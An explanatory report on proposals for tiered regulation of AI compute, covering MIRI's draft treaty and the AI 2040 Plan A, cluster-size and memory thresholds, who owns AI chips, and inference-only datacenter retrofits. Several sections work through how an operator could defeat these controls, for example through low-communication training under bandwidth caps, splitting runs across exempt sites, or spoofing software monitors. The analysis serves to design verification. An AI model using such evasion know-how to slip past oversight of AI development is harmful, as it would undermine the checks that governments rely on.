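# Tiered compute oversight: different rules for large AI datacenters, small clusters and consumer hardware

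## What is tiered compute oversight, and why sort by cluster size?

Tiered compute oversight is an approach to regulating artificial intelligence in which the rules for computing hardware depend on the size of the cluster it belongs to. "Compute" means computing capacity, and a cluster is a set of chips connected so that they can work on one task. Under the strictest rule, engineers refit large datacenters so that they can still run finished AI models but cannot practically train new ones. Owners of small clusters, such as university laboratories and start-ups, report what hardware they have. Consumer hardware, meaning gaming graphics cards, personal computers, phones and consoles, is monitored at most.

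No country runs such a regime. The measures come from people who want governments to be able to slow or stop the development of artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at every mental task. Two of their proposals matter most here. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, contains a draft treaty. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a course called Plan A as a year-by-year scenario.

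The refit is meant to avoid having to shut datacenters down. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that tools for checking what a datacenter computes are not ready to deploy, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching datacenters off and relying on inspectors and satellites. With working tools, the same datacenters could be switched back on to serve customers.

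### Chips, operations and networks

An AI chip is a processor built for AI work in datacenters. Chips differ in speed, so policy writers usually count them in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and two chips that are each half as fast count as one H100-equivalent.

FLOP and FLOP/s are often confused. FLOP counts arithmetic operations, such as those in a training run, while FLOP/s measures the speed of the hardware. They are related as distance is to speed. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One H100 at full speed would need about 128 years for this, and 10,000 of them would need under five days. If the chips reach only half their peak speed, both times double. A treaty can cap a training run in FLOP, but inspectors can determine only FLOP/s from the chips they find in a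 building. To work out what a cluster could have trained, they also need to know how long it ran unobserved.

A model consists largely of numbers called weights. Training sets or changes those weights, and inference runs the finished model to produce outputs. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model, one at the leading edge of capability, may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors to train but only a few to run. Companies fill large datacenters with inference by running many copies at once for many customers, and the copies have little need to exchange data with each other.

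Training is different because all the chips work on the same weights. In the ordinary method, each chip uses its own share of the data to compute a gradient, which gives the direction and amount by which each weight should change. The chips then pool their gradients, apply the same update and begin the next step. A gradient has one entry per weight, and the weights of the largest freely downloadable models come to about a terabyte by Barnett's figure. Training takes a very large number of steps, and the chips repeat this exchange at each one. If the interconnect (the network that carries data between chips, servers and racks) is slow, they spend most of their time waiting.

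Text inference sends far less data out of the building than training does. A question and its answer are each a few thousand bytes, and the heavy traffic stays among the few chips that hold one copy of the model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how this difference could be used to tell the two activities apart without reading anyone's code. A group of chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else can still serve text but cannot efficiently join a larger training run.

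Low-communication training lets groups of chips in different places train one model without a fast network between them. The developer gives each group, whose chips are joined by fast links, its own copy of the model. Each group trains its copy alone for many steps. The groups then calculate how their weights have changed since the last exchange, compress those changes, send them to one another and combine them into a shared model, from which the next round of training starts. This replaces many large exchanges with one small one, though the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make learning less efficient. Because separate groups can work together this way, the size of any single cluster is a poorer guide to what its owner might help to train.

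The largest successful decentralized training run had reached only about 0.1% of frontier size, even with proper AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander. It would be unwise to rely on this figure for long. Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods, and a determined state may be capable of a much larger run than anyone has attempted.

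### The case for sorting by size

Inspection is expensive and intrusive, and most of its cost is per site, so strict checks cost least per unit of compute at the largest clusters. Suppose a treaty requires a resident team wherever AI chips are in use. One team can cover a site with 100,000 chips. If the same chips were spread over clusters of 16, the treaty would need 6,250 teams, each intruding on a different owner to watch a tiny amount of computing.

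This approach suits the way hardware is currently distributed. Barnett reports that the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large datacenters. These datacenters are also hard to hide. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander compares the giant ones to small cities that draw the output of entire power plants, and points out that manufacturers' customer records can help trace the rest. He wrote some of the plan's text but isn't listed as an author.

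At the other end are billions of consumer devices full of private data. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them and think that doing so would be morally undesirable even if it worked. Each device also adds very little computing power. Plan A estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten, that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Small clusters of AI chips fall in between. They are too numerous for resident inspectors and too useful for training to ignore, so a duty to report is a natural compromise.

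One weak point in the argument is that shares can mislead. Scher and colleagues insist that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If the world's stock of compute grows tenfold while a regime keeps monitoring 98% of it, coverage may still look close to complete, but the unmonitored stock has also grown tenfold.

Tiers also change behaviour. Companies train large models in a few large datacenters because that is efficient. Once an agreement forbids large runs, anyone who means to break it has a reason to spread the work across sites with lighter rules. Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that exempting sites with few chips would save effort, but that monitoring even relatively small datacenters might be necessary against a well-resourced state. Where training happens today is therefore weak evidence of where illicit training would happen under a treaty.

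Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms have historically cut the number of operations needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a task that needs a cluster of 10,000 chips now would need about 41 chips in five years. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly factor that range from 3 to 60. A boundary based on cluster size will therefore become outdated unless somebody keeps lowering it or slows research into better algorithms.

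### Two plans with different ends

Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty to halt progress toward superintelligence, because they believe that nobody knows how to make one safe and that finding out could take decades. The treaty would put the United States and China at the head of a coalition that bans training runs above a fixed size, approves and monitors those in a middle range, and leaves the smallest alone. Coalition governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and move every cluster above a low limit (16 H100-equivalents in the draft) into monitored facilities. They would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify. They would respond to countries that refuse with export controls and sanctions at first, and could go as far as disrupting a project. People could keep using existing AI.

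The drafters acknowledge that the treaty would mean forgoing beneficial capabilities, giving up the American lead, risking leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and imposing losses on industry and financial markets. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist.

Plan A aims for slower and more open AI development. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, but would have arrived in 2030 if the United States and China had not intervened. The two countries make their deal in 2029. According to Astral Codex Ten's outline, they take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move them into secure datacenters that each side may audit. The project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

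What happens inside those datacenters changes over time. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) points out that the plan's supplement on verification puts inference-only checks first and verified training after them. In the early 2030s, existing companies resume training new models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the middle of the decade, they stop at about the level of the most gifted humans and use those systems to work on making a superintelligence safe.

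Astral Codex Ten argues that waiting, which MIRI favors, has its own dangers. Arms-control deals tend to break down over time; the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran began to fall apart after barely two years. The project calculates that a government that had hidden the missing 1.5% of chips could reach a decisive advantage in somewhat more than a decade. And if dangerous training ever fits on the hardware of an ordinary university department, inspectors can't give either side much assurance. MIRI sees these dangers too, but its response is to restrict research so that the hardware limits stay effective for longer.

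The plans take almost opposite approaches to research. Plan A requires companies to publish their AI research so that every country can see what the others are doing. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that limits on giant clusters will not protect anyone if researchers can still find and share an algorithm that makes modest hardware enough for dangerous AI. Others replied that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that most such progress requires a lot of compute. If they are right about compute, controlling the top tier also makes the lower tiers safer, because the discoveries that would make small clusters dangerous mostly require large ones. If they are wrong, publishing research lets anyone with a few chips use each discovery. The participants offered little evidence either way.

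The two aims place different demands on a refitted datacenter. Under MIRI's treaty, the barrier against large training runs might have to hold for decades against a state that owns the building. In Plan A, it has to hold only until the next stage, which poses the harder technical problem. Lui considers it more demanding to verify that permitted training stays within agreed limits than to verify that no training takes place, and warns against relying entirely on the easier task. Both plans still need the easier task to work. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, lists inference-only retrofit kits among the things hardware engineers should be building. The AI Futures Project has since also proposed a milder first step. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) proposes that AI companies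 regularly report how they divide their compute between research, safety work and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports.

### The condition: existing models must be safe to run

An inference-only rule treats training a model as dangerous and running one as harmless. That holds only while existing models are tolerable. Barnett, a co-author of the MIRI draft, says the regime permits inference on existing systems because they are not catastrophically dangerous. "Catastrophically dangerous" covers models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, models that could substantially help to develop such a system, and models that somebody could modify into either kind.

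A datacenter could comply with a ban on training while running thousands of copies of a model that can do AI research, and those copies could produce algorithms that make the ban obsolete. To prevent this, governments would have to control inference too, either by detecting forbidden uses or by confirming that chips run only approved models.

Sorting by cluster size would also stop being useful. A model that took 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run, so a previously harmless small cluster could run a dangerous system. Governments could not reverse this by deleting the model, because training leaves copies of the weights on many machines, and Barnett regards proving to a rival state that every copy is gone as an unsolved problem. For these reasons, both MIRI papers urge governments to act before such a model exists.

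People already dispute whether the condition still holds. In 2026 the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable out of concern that people could use it for hacking and terrorism, then allowed it back after Anthropic promised more safeguards, according to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. An inference-only retrofit would not prevent such misuse, because it still lets people run finished models. Safeguards like Anthropic's work only while the company keeps the weights on its own servers, so they don't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Alexander expected open-weight models to match Fable within 6 to 12 months if trends continued. Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030 but leave those already in circulation alone.

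## Where would the lines between the tiers fall, and how much compute is in each?

A regime with three tiers needs an upper line, above which clusters are large enough to refit and inspect, and a lower line, below which owners don't have to report anything. The closest legal precedent is a single reporting line that the United States adopted in 2023 and dropped in 2025. The lowest line in a detailed proposal is in MIRI's draft treaty, and it is about 6,300 times lower than the US line.

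### A line at 100,000 chips and a line at 16

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required owners to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The rule applied only if a fast network connected the chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the minimum speed as 300 Gbit/s. Running at full speed, such a cluster performs 10²⁶ FLOP in under twelve days, which was also the threshold at which developers had to report a training run. The order therefore applied almost entirely to companies with giant sites.

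Scher and colleagues set the line at 16 H100-equivalents, or 15,840 TFLOP/s (a TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second). Any larger cluster would have to be kept in a monitored facility, a far heavier requirement than filing a report. Their examples include every supercomputer and three eight-GPU H100 servers in one building. Two such servers have exactly 16 GPUs and would be exempt. The rule would apply to many university computing centers and start-ups but almost no private individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025.

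The threshold of 16 H100s fits the draft treaty's limits on training. The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Scher and colleagues assume that a small cluster calculates with 8-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's speed, but achieves only half of its peak, which cancels the gain. Sixteen H100s then need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The protection is weaker for existing models, because the draft caps their further training at 10²³ FLOP, which takes about ten weeks at the same speed.

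A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is also close to the lowest enforceable one. The drafters think that datacenters with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect real difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster, but an appendix allows two years for clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. The drafters still accept that the threshold may have to drop to 8.

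The draft treaty has no tier in which owners only have to report. Sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are, with monitoring equipment added, while clusters below 1,000 would have to move into larger facilities. A regime that leaves small clusters in place needs an upper limit on their size. A limit between 1,000 and 10,000 looks sensible because intelligence services have some chance of finding an undeclared site of that size. Training time doesn't provide a clear limit. On the draft's assumptions, a cluster of 10,000 finishes a banned run in little more than a day, one of 1,000 in twelve days and one of 100 in four months. A reporting tier that covers clusters much above 16 H100-equivalents therefore depends on honest reports and on checks of those reports, because the hardware is fast enough for a banned run.

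### Memory as a second measure

Both thresholds measure speed, but memory also determines what a cluster can train. During training, chips have to store the weights, the gradients and, usually, running averages that help set the size of each update. Rahman, who works at MIRI, calculates that 16 H100s, with 1,280 GB of memory between them, can train a model of about 91 billion weights, which is 14 bytes per weight. Running the same model takes only one or two bytes per weight. If a model doesn't fit, its developer has to split it between clusters connected by slow links or train a smaller one on more data than is efficient.

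Because some chips have much more memory for their speed than others, Rahman finds that a cluster can stay below the treaty's speed limit and still have far more memory than the drafters had in mind, which makes it more useful for low-communication training. The paper therefore proposes a second limit of 1,280 GB of memory. (In one place it gives 4,000 GB, apparently by mistake.) The treaty would then cover any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory.

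Rahman estimates that the change would cut the largest model that fits in one unregistered cluster from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. Somebody training illegally would need roughly five times as many clusters for a model of the same quality, and every extra site means more purchases and more staff who might disclose the project. The factor of five is rough because it comes from a simulator, and several of the simulator's efficiency estimates rest on experiments with at most 16 groups of chips and models of at most 16 billion weights. The limit also wouldn't restrict inference much, since a cluster just under 1,280 GB could still run the largest freely downloadable models.

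### One server that crosses both lines

Rahman expects the memory limit to burden few people, because research workstations and standard eight-GPU servers, at 640 GB, fall well below it. Servers with H100s do, but the servers that have replaced them do not.

NVIDIA (2026) lists its DGX B200, a server with eight B200 chips, at 1,440 GB of memory and 36,000 TFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. The chips run half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so the server reaches 18,000 TFLOP/s, or 18.2 H100-equivalents. Rahman's figures for a 72-chip system of the same generation give the same result. A single DGX B200 therefore exceeds the speed line by 14% and the memory line by 12.5%.

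The treaty draft counts only dense operations, but manufacturers often advertise "sparse" speeds, which are twice as high because they include multiplications by zero that the chip skips. NVIDIA's published figure of 36,000 TFLOP/s for eight B200s in 16-bit arithmetic is sparse, so an inspector has to halve it to 18,000 TFLOP/s.

| Hardware | Dense 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | Memory (GB) |
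|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty line with Rahman's addition | 15,840 | 16 | 1,280 |
| Eight H100s | 7,920 | 8 | 640 |
| Eight B200s | 18,000 | 18.2 | 1,440 |
| Eight B300s | 18,000 | 18.2 | 2,100 |
| Four Rubin chips (preliminary) | 16,000 | 16.2 | 1,152 |

Servers like these are now ordinary purchases. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the B300 accounted for most of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026, while the H100's share had dropped below 10%.

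A university laboratory that owns two H100 servers has exactly 16 H100-equivalents, so it is exempt. If it replaces both with one B200 server, it falls under the full treaty. The government must then record the server's location, serial numbers and network links in a register and update the entry every 90 days. Moving the server requires 14 days' notice and official approval, and a broken chip counts as working until somebody certifies its destruction. The laboratory would probably have to send the server to a larger datacenter and use it remotely. Scher and colleagues don't find this overly onerous, because cloud customers already work that way. A hospital research group that has to keep patient data on its own premises might disagree. In a regime with a reporting tier, the same laboratory would only have to declare its hardware.

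The problem gets worse with NVIDIA's next-generation Rubin chip, for which the company gives preliminary speeds of 4,000 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 17,500 in 8-bit. Four of these chips cross the speed line if officials count 16-bit operations, but two are enough if they count 8-bit operations, because a Rubin chip then equals 8.8 H100s instead of 4. The draft defines an H100-equivalent both by its 16-bit speed and by a formula that multiplies speed by the number of bits. The two definitions agree for an H100 but not for Rubin, and it is unclear from the text which one applies.

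Falling hardware prices are a reason to raise the threshold over time, although better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Rahman cites an estimate that computing speed per dollar grows 37% a year. At that rate, the price of a cluster at the threshold halves in a little over two years, so a fixed limit meant to spare hobbyists and small firms would gradually begin to cover them. Rahman assumes growth of only 6% a year if a treaty restricted chip development, in which case the price would take about twelve years to halve.

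Under the draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the number immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. This procedure suits emergencies better than routine updates. A schedule of revisions, agreed in advance and tied to measured progress in chips and algorithms, would leave less to negotiate each time.

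### When is a graphics card an AI chip?

Regulators also have to decide which chips count toward the lower threshold. Scher and colleagues define AI chips as circuits designed primarily for AI, but add hardware that people can effectively repurpose for it, which could include a great many gaming cards. They acknowledge that there is no clear dividing line, so they rely on total capacity. Chips count if their owner could set them up to train or run AI and together they exceed 16 H100-equivalents. Governments would also make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, which a single B200 exceeds.

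Workstation cards show why a definition based on purpose would fail. NVIDIA sells its RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell in versions for desktop workstations and for servers. Gupte's *Where AI and Graphics Converge*, a post on NVIDIA's blog, presents the server version as a datacenter chip for both AI and graphics. An architect who renders buildings and a firm that runs a chatbot may buy the same product. Officials could tell the two buyers apart only by asking how they intended to use it, and either could change plans after the sale.

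Counting capacity avoids this difficulty, but Rahman's memory limit partly brings it back because it counts only high-bandwidth memory, a costly type stacked next to the processor. This exempts rendering farms, whose cards use ordinary graphics memory, but the RTX PRO 6000 also uses graphics memory, with 96 GB per card. Supermicro's *SuperServer SRS-48UAC-RTXPRO* advertises a cluster of up to 256 of these cards with 24,000 GB in total, none of which would count. The speed line would still cover a cluster that size, since each card needs only a sixteenth of an H100's speed for the cluster to reach it. But the memory test would not catch smaller groups of these cards that fall below the speed line. Counting all memory attached to the processors would close the gap, but some film studios would then have to register.

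### Sixteen GPUs beside a house

SPAN, a San Francisco company that makes smart electrical panels, has begun to put these cards outside people's homes. Its product, XFRA, is a cabinet about the size of an air conditioner that runs on a house's spare electrical capacity. SPAN (2026) describes the cabinets as one distributed network that will sell computing, mainly inference, to cloud providers. Each cabinet holds 16 server-edition RTX PRO 6000s and draws about 12.5 kilowatts, according to Scientific American's *Could the next AI data center be attached to your house?*, so about 8,000 cabinets would match the power demand of a medium-sized datacenter.

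The network is still tiny. Komando (2026), in *No, Nvidia won’t pay you $22,000 to put a data center*, reported on 2 December that about 100 units were in testing, all at newly built homes, with a wider American rollout planned for 2027. SPAN's chief revenue officer told Fortune that the company expects to add more than a gigawatt a year from 2027. That target is best read as a sales plan, as one gigawatt would take 80,000 homes and 1.28 million cards. Jonathan Koomey, a datacenter energy researcher, told Scientific American that the scheme's benefits would have to outweigh the economies of scale of purpose-built sites.

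A single cabinet would probably fall below both lines. None of its 1,536 GB of memory is high-bandwidth, and it could exceed the speed line only if each card were faster than an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, which would be surprising for a workstation-class card. It is harder to say whether the whole fleet counts as one cluster.

A network of home computers would not have counted as a cluster under the 2023 order, whatever its size, because home internet connections are far slower than 300 Gbit/s. The MIRI draft is less clear. It treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the bandwidth between machines adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Read literally, the bandwidth test would cover about 440 homes with the average American upload speed of 57 Mbit/s, because their combined bandwidth exceeds 25 Gbit/s. But the draft explains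 that 25 Gbit/s was chosen because it is faster than internet connections outside datacenters, so the test is presumably meant to apply to the link between one machine and another.

The remaining test is whether the cabinets work together. SPAN can move jobs from one home to another, and it markets the fleet as a single network. But when the fleet answers chatbot questions, each cabinet handles its own without help from the others. If shared management is enough to make a cluster, the fleet is covered and would have to move into monitored facilities, which would end the business. If only joint computation counts, the fleet is exempt until its operator installs different software. That change might matter, because low-communication training lets distant machines train a model together while exchanging little data. Another clause in the draft forbids countries to spread AI chips over so many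 places that nobody can monitor them, and it seems to rule out 80,000 homes on either reading.

A reporting tier could handle this case more easily if each operator had to report all the machines it runs, wherever they are. SPAN must know where its cabinets are to send them work, so it could file one report for the entire fleet. Inspectors could still choose which sites to visit based on their size. A rule applied only to individual sites would treat the fleet as thousands of small exempt clusters and would not cover the company that controls them.

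### Who owns the compute, and where it is

A few companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a world stock of around 20 million. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the four largest American owners. Epoch AI bases its estimates on company accounts, analysts' reports and media coverage.

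The total goes out of date quickly. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. If that pace continued through 2026, the total is now somewhere near 60 million, though this is an extrapolation.

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for five leading developers in December 2025 that total about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, with wide margins of error, or roughly 30% of the implied world stock. Much of the rest serves other cloud customers or selects posts and advertisements for Google and Meta. Refitting all large datacenters would therefore affect many businesses that have nothing to do with frontier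 models. It would require negotiating with relatively few companies, though, because a handful of owners control most of the machines.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes the gaps in these figures. They exclude smuggled chips and the foreign cloud capacity that Chinese companies rent. They also don't show which country a chip is in, and Epoch assigns a significant minority of the stock to unnamed "Other" owners. Epoch counts most chips when the manufacturer books the sale, which can be months before they are switched on. It converts chips into H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed, so its totals don't translate exactly into the treaty's units.

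The share of compute in large sites is less certain than the share that large companies own. Scher and colleagues model cluster sizes with a Pareto distribution, in which each tenfold increase in size reduces the number of clusters by a constant factor. If that factor is below ten, the big clusters hold most of the compute. They fitted the curve to a dataset of known clusters that, by Epoch AI's own estimate, covered only 10 to 20% of computing power in early 2025. The dataset included less than 4% of the custom chips of Google, the largest owner of compute. Large sites probably hold most AI chips, but this evidence is too incomplete to support a precise percentage for sites above 1,000 or 10,000 chips.

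The amount of compute in small clusters is even harder to estimate. About 24% of the stock belongs to owners other than the five big American companies and the Chinese ones, but that share includes large cloud firms and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, so small clusters outside those groups must hold considerably less. Even one percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents in the stock would be 200,000, enough for 12,500 clusters of 16.

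Epoch's totals cover AI chips and exclude gaming cards, personal computers, phones and consoles. Plan A estimates that a frontier training run would take 5 to 10% of all phones and computers, so the whole stock would be enough for roughly 10 to 20 such runs. That estimate depends on what counts as a frontier run and how much work each device could contribute, so it is too uncertain to add to Epoch's totals or to use in setting a threshold.

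## How can a large datacenter be limited to inference?

An inference-only retrofit works by slowing communication between racks. Engineers would remove one network, limit the speed of the other, and periodically erase the machines' memory. Nobody has made all of these changes to a working datacenter, so the evidence for the retrofit is limited to calculations and a few small experiments.

### The backend and the frontend

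A rack is a tall cabinet of chips mounted on slide-in trays. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, the usual example in these proposals, holds 72 AI chips. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) describes three layers of networking. One connects chips into a single computing resource, another extends the work across racks and datacenters, and a front-end network feeds the whole system.

A retrofit would leave the links inside each rack unchanged, because the chips that share one copy of a model need them. It would change the other two network layers, the backend and the frontend. The backend connects the racks and carries gradients during training. The frontend carries prompts and answers, and occasionally the weights of a model that a rack is about to run.

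*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the traffic needed for training and for inference, using DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, as an example. At two bytes per weight, the model's gradients come to 1.3 TB, which every copy of the model has to send and receive at each training step. If a step takes ten seconds, the traffic is well over 100 GB/s. A rack of 72 chips serving the same model to customers needs only about 1.4 MB/s, even if each chip handles 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. Training therefore needs roughly 100,000 times as much communication. The estimate is crude, but the gap would still be wide if it were off by a factor of ten.

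### Removing the backend

The first step is to unplug the fast cables between racks. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer puts their speed at about 400 GB/s and thinks governments could remove them securely if they had a year to prepare. This is probably the easiest measure to inspect, because inspectors can see whether a cable is missing.

Removing the backend does little by itself to prevent training, because the developer could send the gradients over the frontend, which is also fast. An ordinary datacenter link of 400 Gbit/s carries 50 GB per second, so one full update of a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would cross it in 20 seconds.

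The frontend network therefore needs a bandwidth limit at each rack. If the limit applied only to the cable that leaves the building, the racks inside could still train together.

### Capping the frontend

If each rack could send and receive only 10 MB/s, the trillion-byte update would take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. In ordinary training the racks exchange an update at every step, so a step that used to take ten seconds would take more than a day, making training about 10,000 times slower.

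Low-communication training avoids most of this delay. The largest published run of this kind produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that the participants worked over ordinary internet connections, exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold. At the usual six operations per weight per token, the run took nearly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the amount at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training.

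The model performs respectably, but at the level of older models. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional datacenter and released in 2023. It did worse than Llama on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues note that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the two models used different training data and methods.

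The compression ratio is relative to 32-bit numbers, which take four bytes each. A trillion-weight update would shrink from 4 TB to about 27 GB, and a rack limited to 10 MB/s could send it in 46 minutes. With 30 steps of ten seconds between exchanges, the rack would compute for five minutes and then spend 46 minutes sending the result, so training would be roughly ten times slower.

Even with a tenfold slowdown, a site with 100,000 H100s would have the training power of 10,000, enough to finish a banned run in little more than a day under the MIRI draft's assumptions. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much compute stays unmonitored anyway. Another tenfold improvement in compression would cut the sending time to under five minutes and remove most of the remaining delay.

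The figure is also extrapolated from a much smaller run. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which describes the training method, gives a maximum of 20 groups for the 72-billion-weight model. A datacenter with 100,000 chips in racks of 72 would have about 1,400 groups, and learning may become much less efficient when so many copies diverge between exchanges. The 46 minutes also cover only sending, but Covenant's participants had to download one another's updates too. With 20 racks and no better way to combine the updates, downloading at 10 MB/s would take more than 14 hours per exchange. The true slowdown could therefore be far greater than tenfold, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

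The level at which regulators set the cap also matters a lot, and proposals differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Clymer suggests 100 KB/s per rack. That figure is based on Google's published volume of text, which works out to about 20 KB/s of input per rack's worth of Google's chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used 1 MB/s for small test machines. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from a company that wants to build such equipment, recommends 1 Gbit/s (125 MB/s) per rack. Lucid started from the most a fully loaded rack could need, whereas Clymer started from an average.

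| Cap | Full update (1 TB) | Compressed update (27 GB) | Loading a 6 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 KB/s (Clymer) | 116 days | 3 days | 1.9 years |
| 1 MB/s (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | 12 days | 7.6 hours | 69 days |
| 10 MB/s (the example above) | 28 hours | 46 minutes | 7 days |
| 125 MB/s (Lucid Computing) | 2.2 hours | under 4 minutes | 13 hours |

At Lucid's cap, the compressed update arrives before the next one is due, so the cap would hardly slow this kind of training. Lucid relies instead on memory as the obstacle. A GB200 rack has 13.5 TB of fast memory on its AI chips, enough to run a model with 6 trillion weights, which is Lucid's guess at the size of Claude Fable. At Rahman's figure of 14 bytes per weight for training, the same rack can train a model with slightly under a trillion weights.

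A single training copy of a model ten times the size of Fable would need 36 racks if it used only that fast memory, and at least 16 if it also used the slower memory attached to the racks' ordinary processors. Those racks would have to pass intermediate results to each other constantly, and exchanging updates less often wouldn't reduce this traffic. Lucid would also install routers that send each request to a random rack, so that no rack can reliably reach a particular partner. The company estimates that training such a model under these conditions would take at least 350 times as many chips or 350 times as long.

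An AI research tool produced that estimate, and nobody has built the design or tried to defeat it. The figure depends on auditors, not the operator, deciding which racks sit behind which router. It also doesn't cover models that fit into one rack, which Lucid Computing leaves to stronger checks at a later stage. A generous cap may therefore stop anyone from training a model much larger than today's, but a ban on all large training runs needs a tighter cap.

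### Tests on real chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin, supervised by Aaron Scher of MIRI, tested interconnect limits on a small scale. They rented two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each, connected them by a 100 Gbit/s link, and recorded the traffic between them under different workloads.

Ordinary training of two small language models produced a steady 2 to 3 GB/s of traffic. Answering text questions with Llama 2 70B averaged about 10 KB/s. The researchers also tested image and video generation, which they had worried might look like training. Image generation peaked at about 700 KB/s. Generating short video clips produced less traffic because each clip took so long to compute.

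They then trained an eight-billion-weight model with a low-communication method that exchanged data every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, and came in occasional bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s instead of a steady stream. An alarm set at 1 MB/s still detected the run easily.

Detecting a training run is different from preventing it. At a hard limit of 1 MB/s, the ordinary run's 10 TB would take nearly four months to cross the link, while the low-communication version's 100 GB would take 28 hours. At the speeds the researchers measured, the ordinary run must have needed about an hour and a half of traffic, so the cap would have slowed it about two-thousandfold and the low-communication version perhaps twentyfold. These are rough figures for a very small model, but they suggest that a cap is much weaker against the method a cheater would choose.

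The set-up was also unlike a real datacenter. Each model fitted on one or two chips, so the tests provide little evidence about models spread over dozens. The monitoring ran as software on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable" in that form. Under a treaty between rivals, equipment that the operator can't alter would have to enforce the limit.

According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the engineering firm Amodo Design has built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of each tray using data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. They consider the prototype a success and further evidence that such limits are viable, though they don't report its speeds or any attempts to break it. A limit on each tray would be stricter than one on each rack, since a tray holds only a few chips, but it would also hinder any model that needs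 the whole rack.

### Wiping the memory

Even a slow connection can carry a lot of data over months, so periodic memory wipes are meant to stop a rack from gradually building up an undeclared model. The operator erases everything, proves that the memory was erased, and reloads only approved weights. With a bandwidth cap of 10 MB/s, a rack could take in at most 864 GB between daily wipes, slightly less than a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight, or 36 GB between hourly wipes. A compressed update would still fit in 36 GB, but the changes that accumulate over a long training run are probably much harder to compress than a single update.

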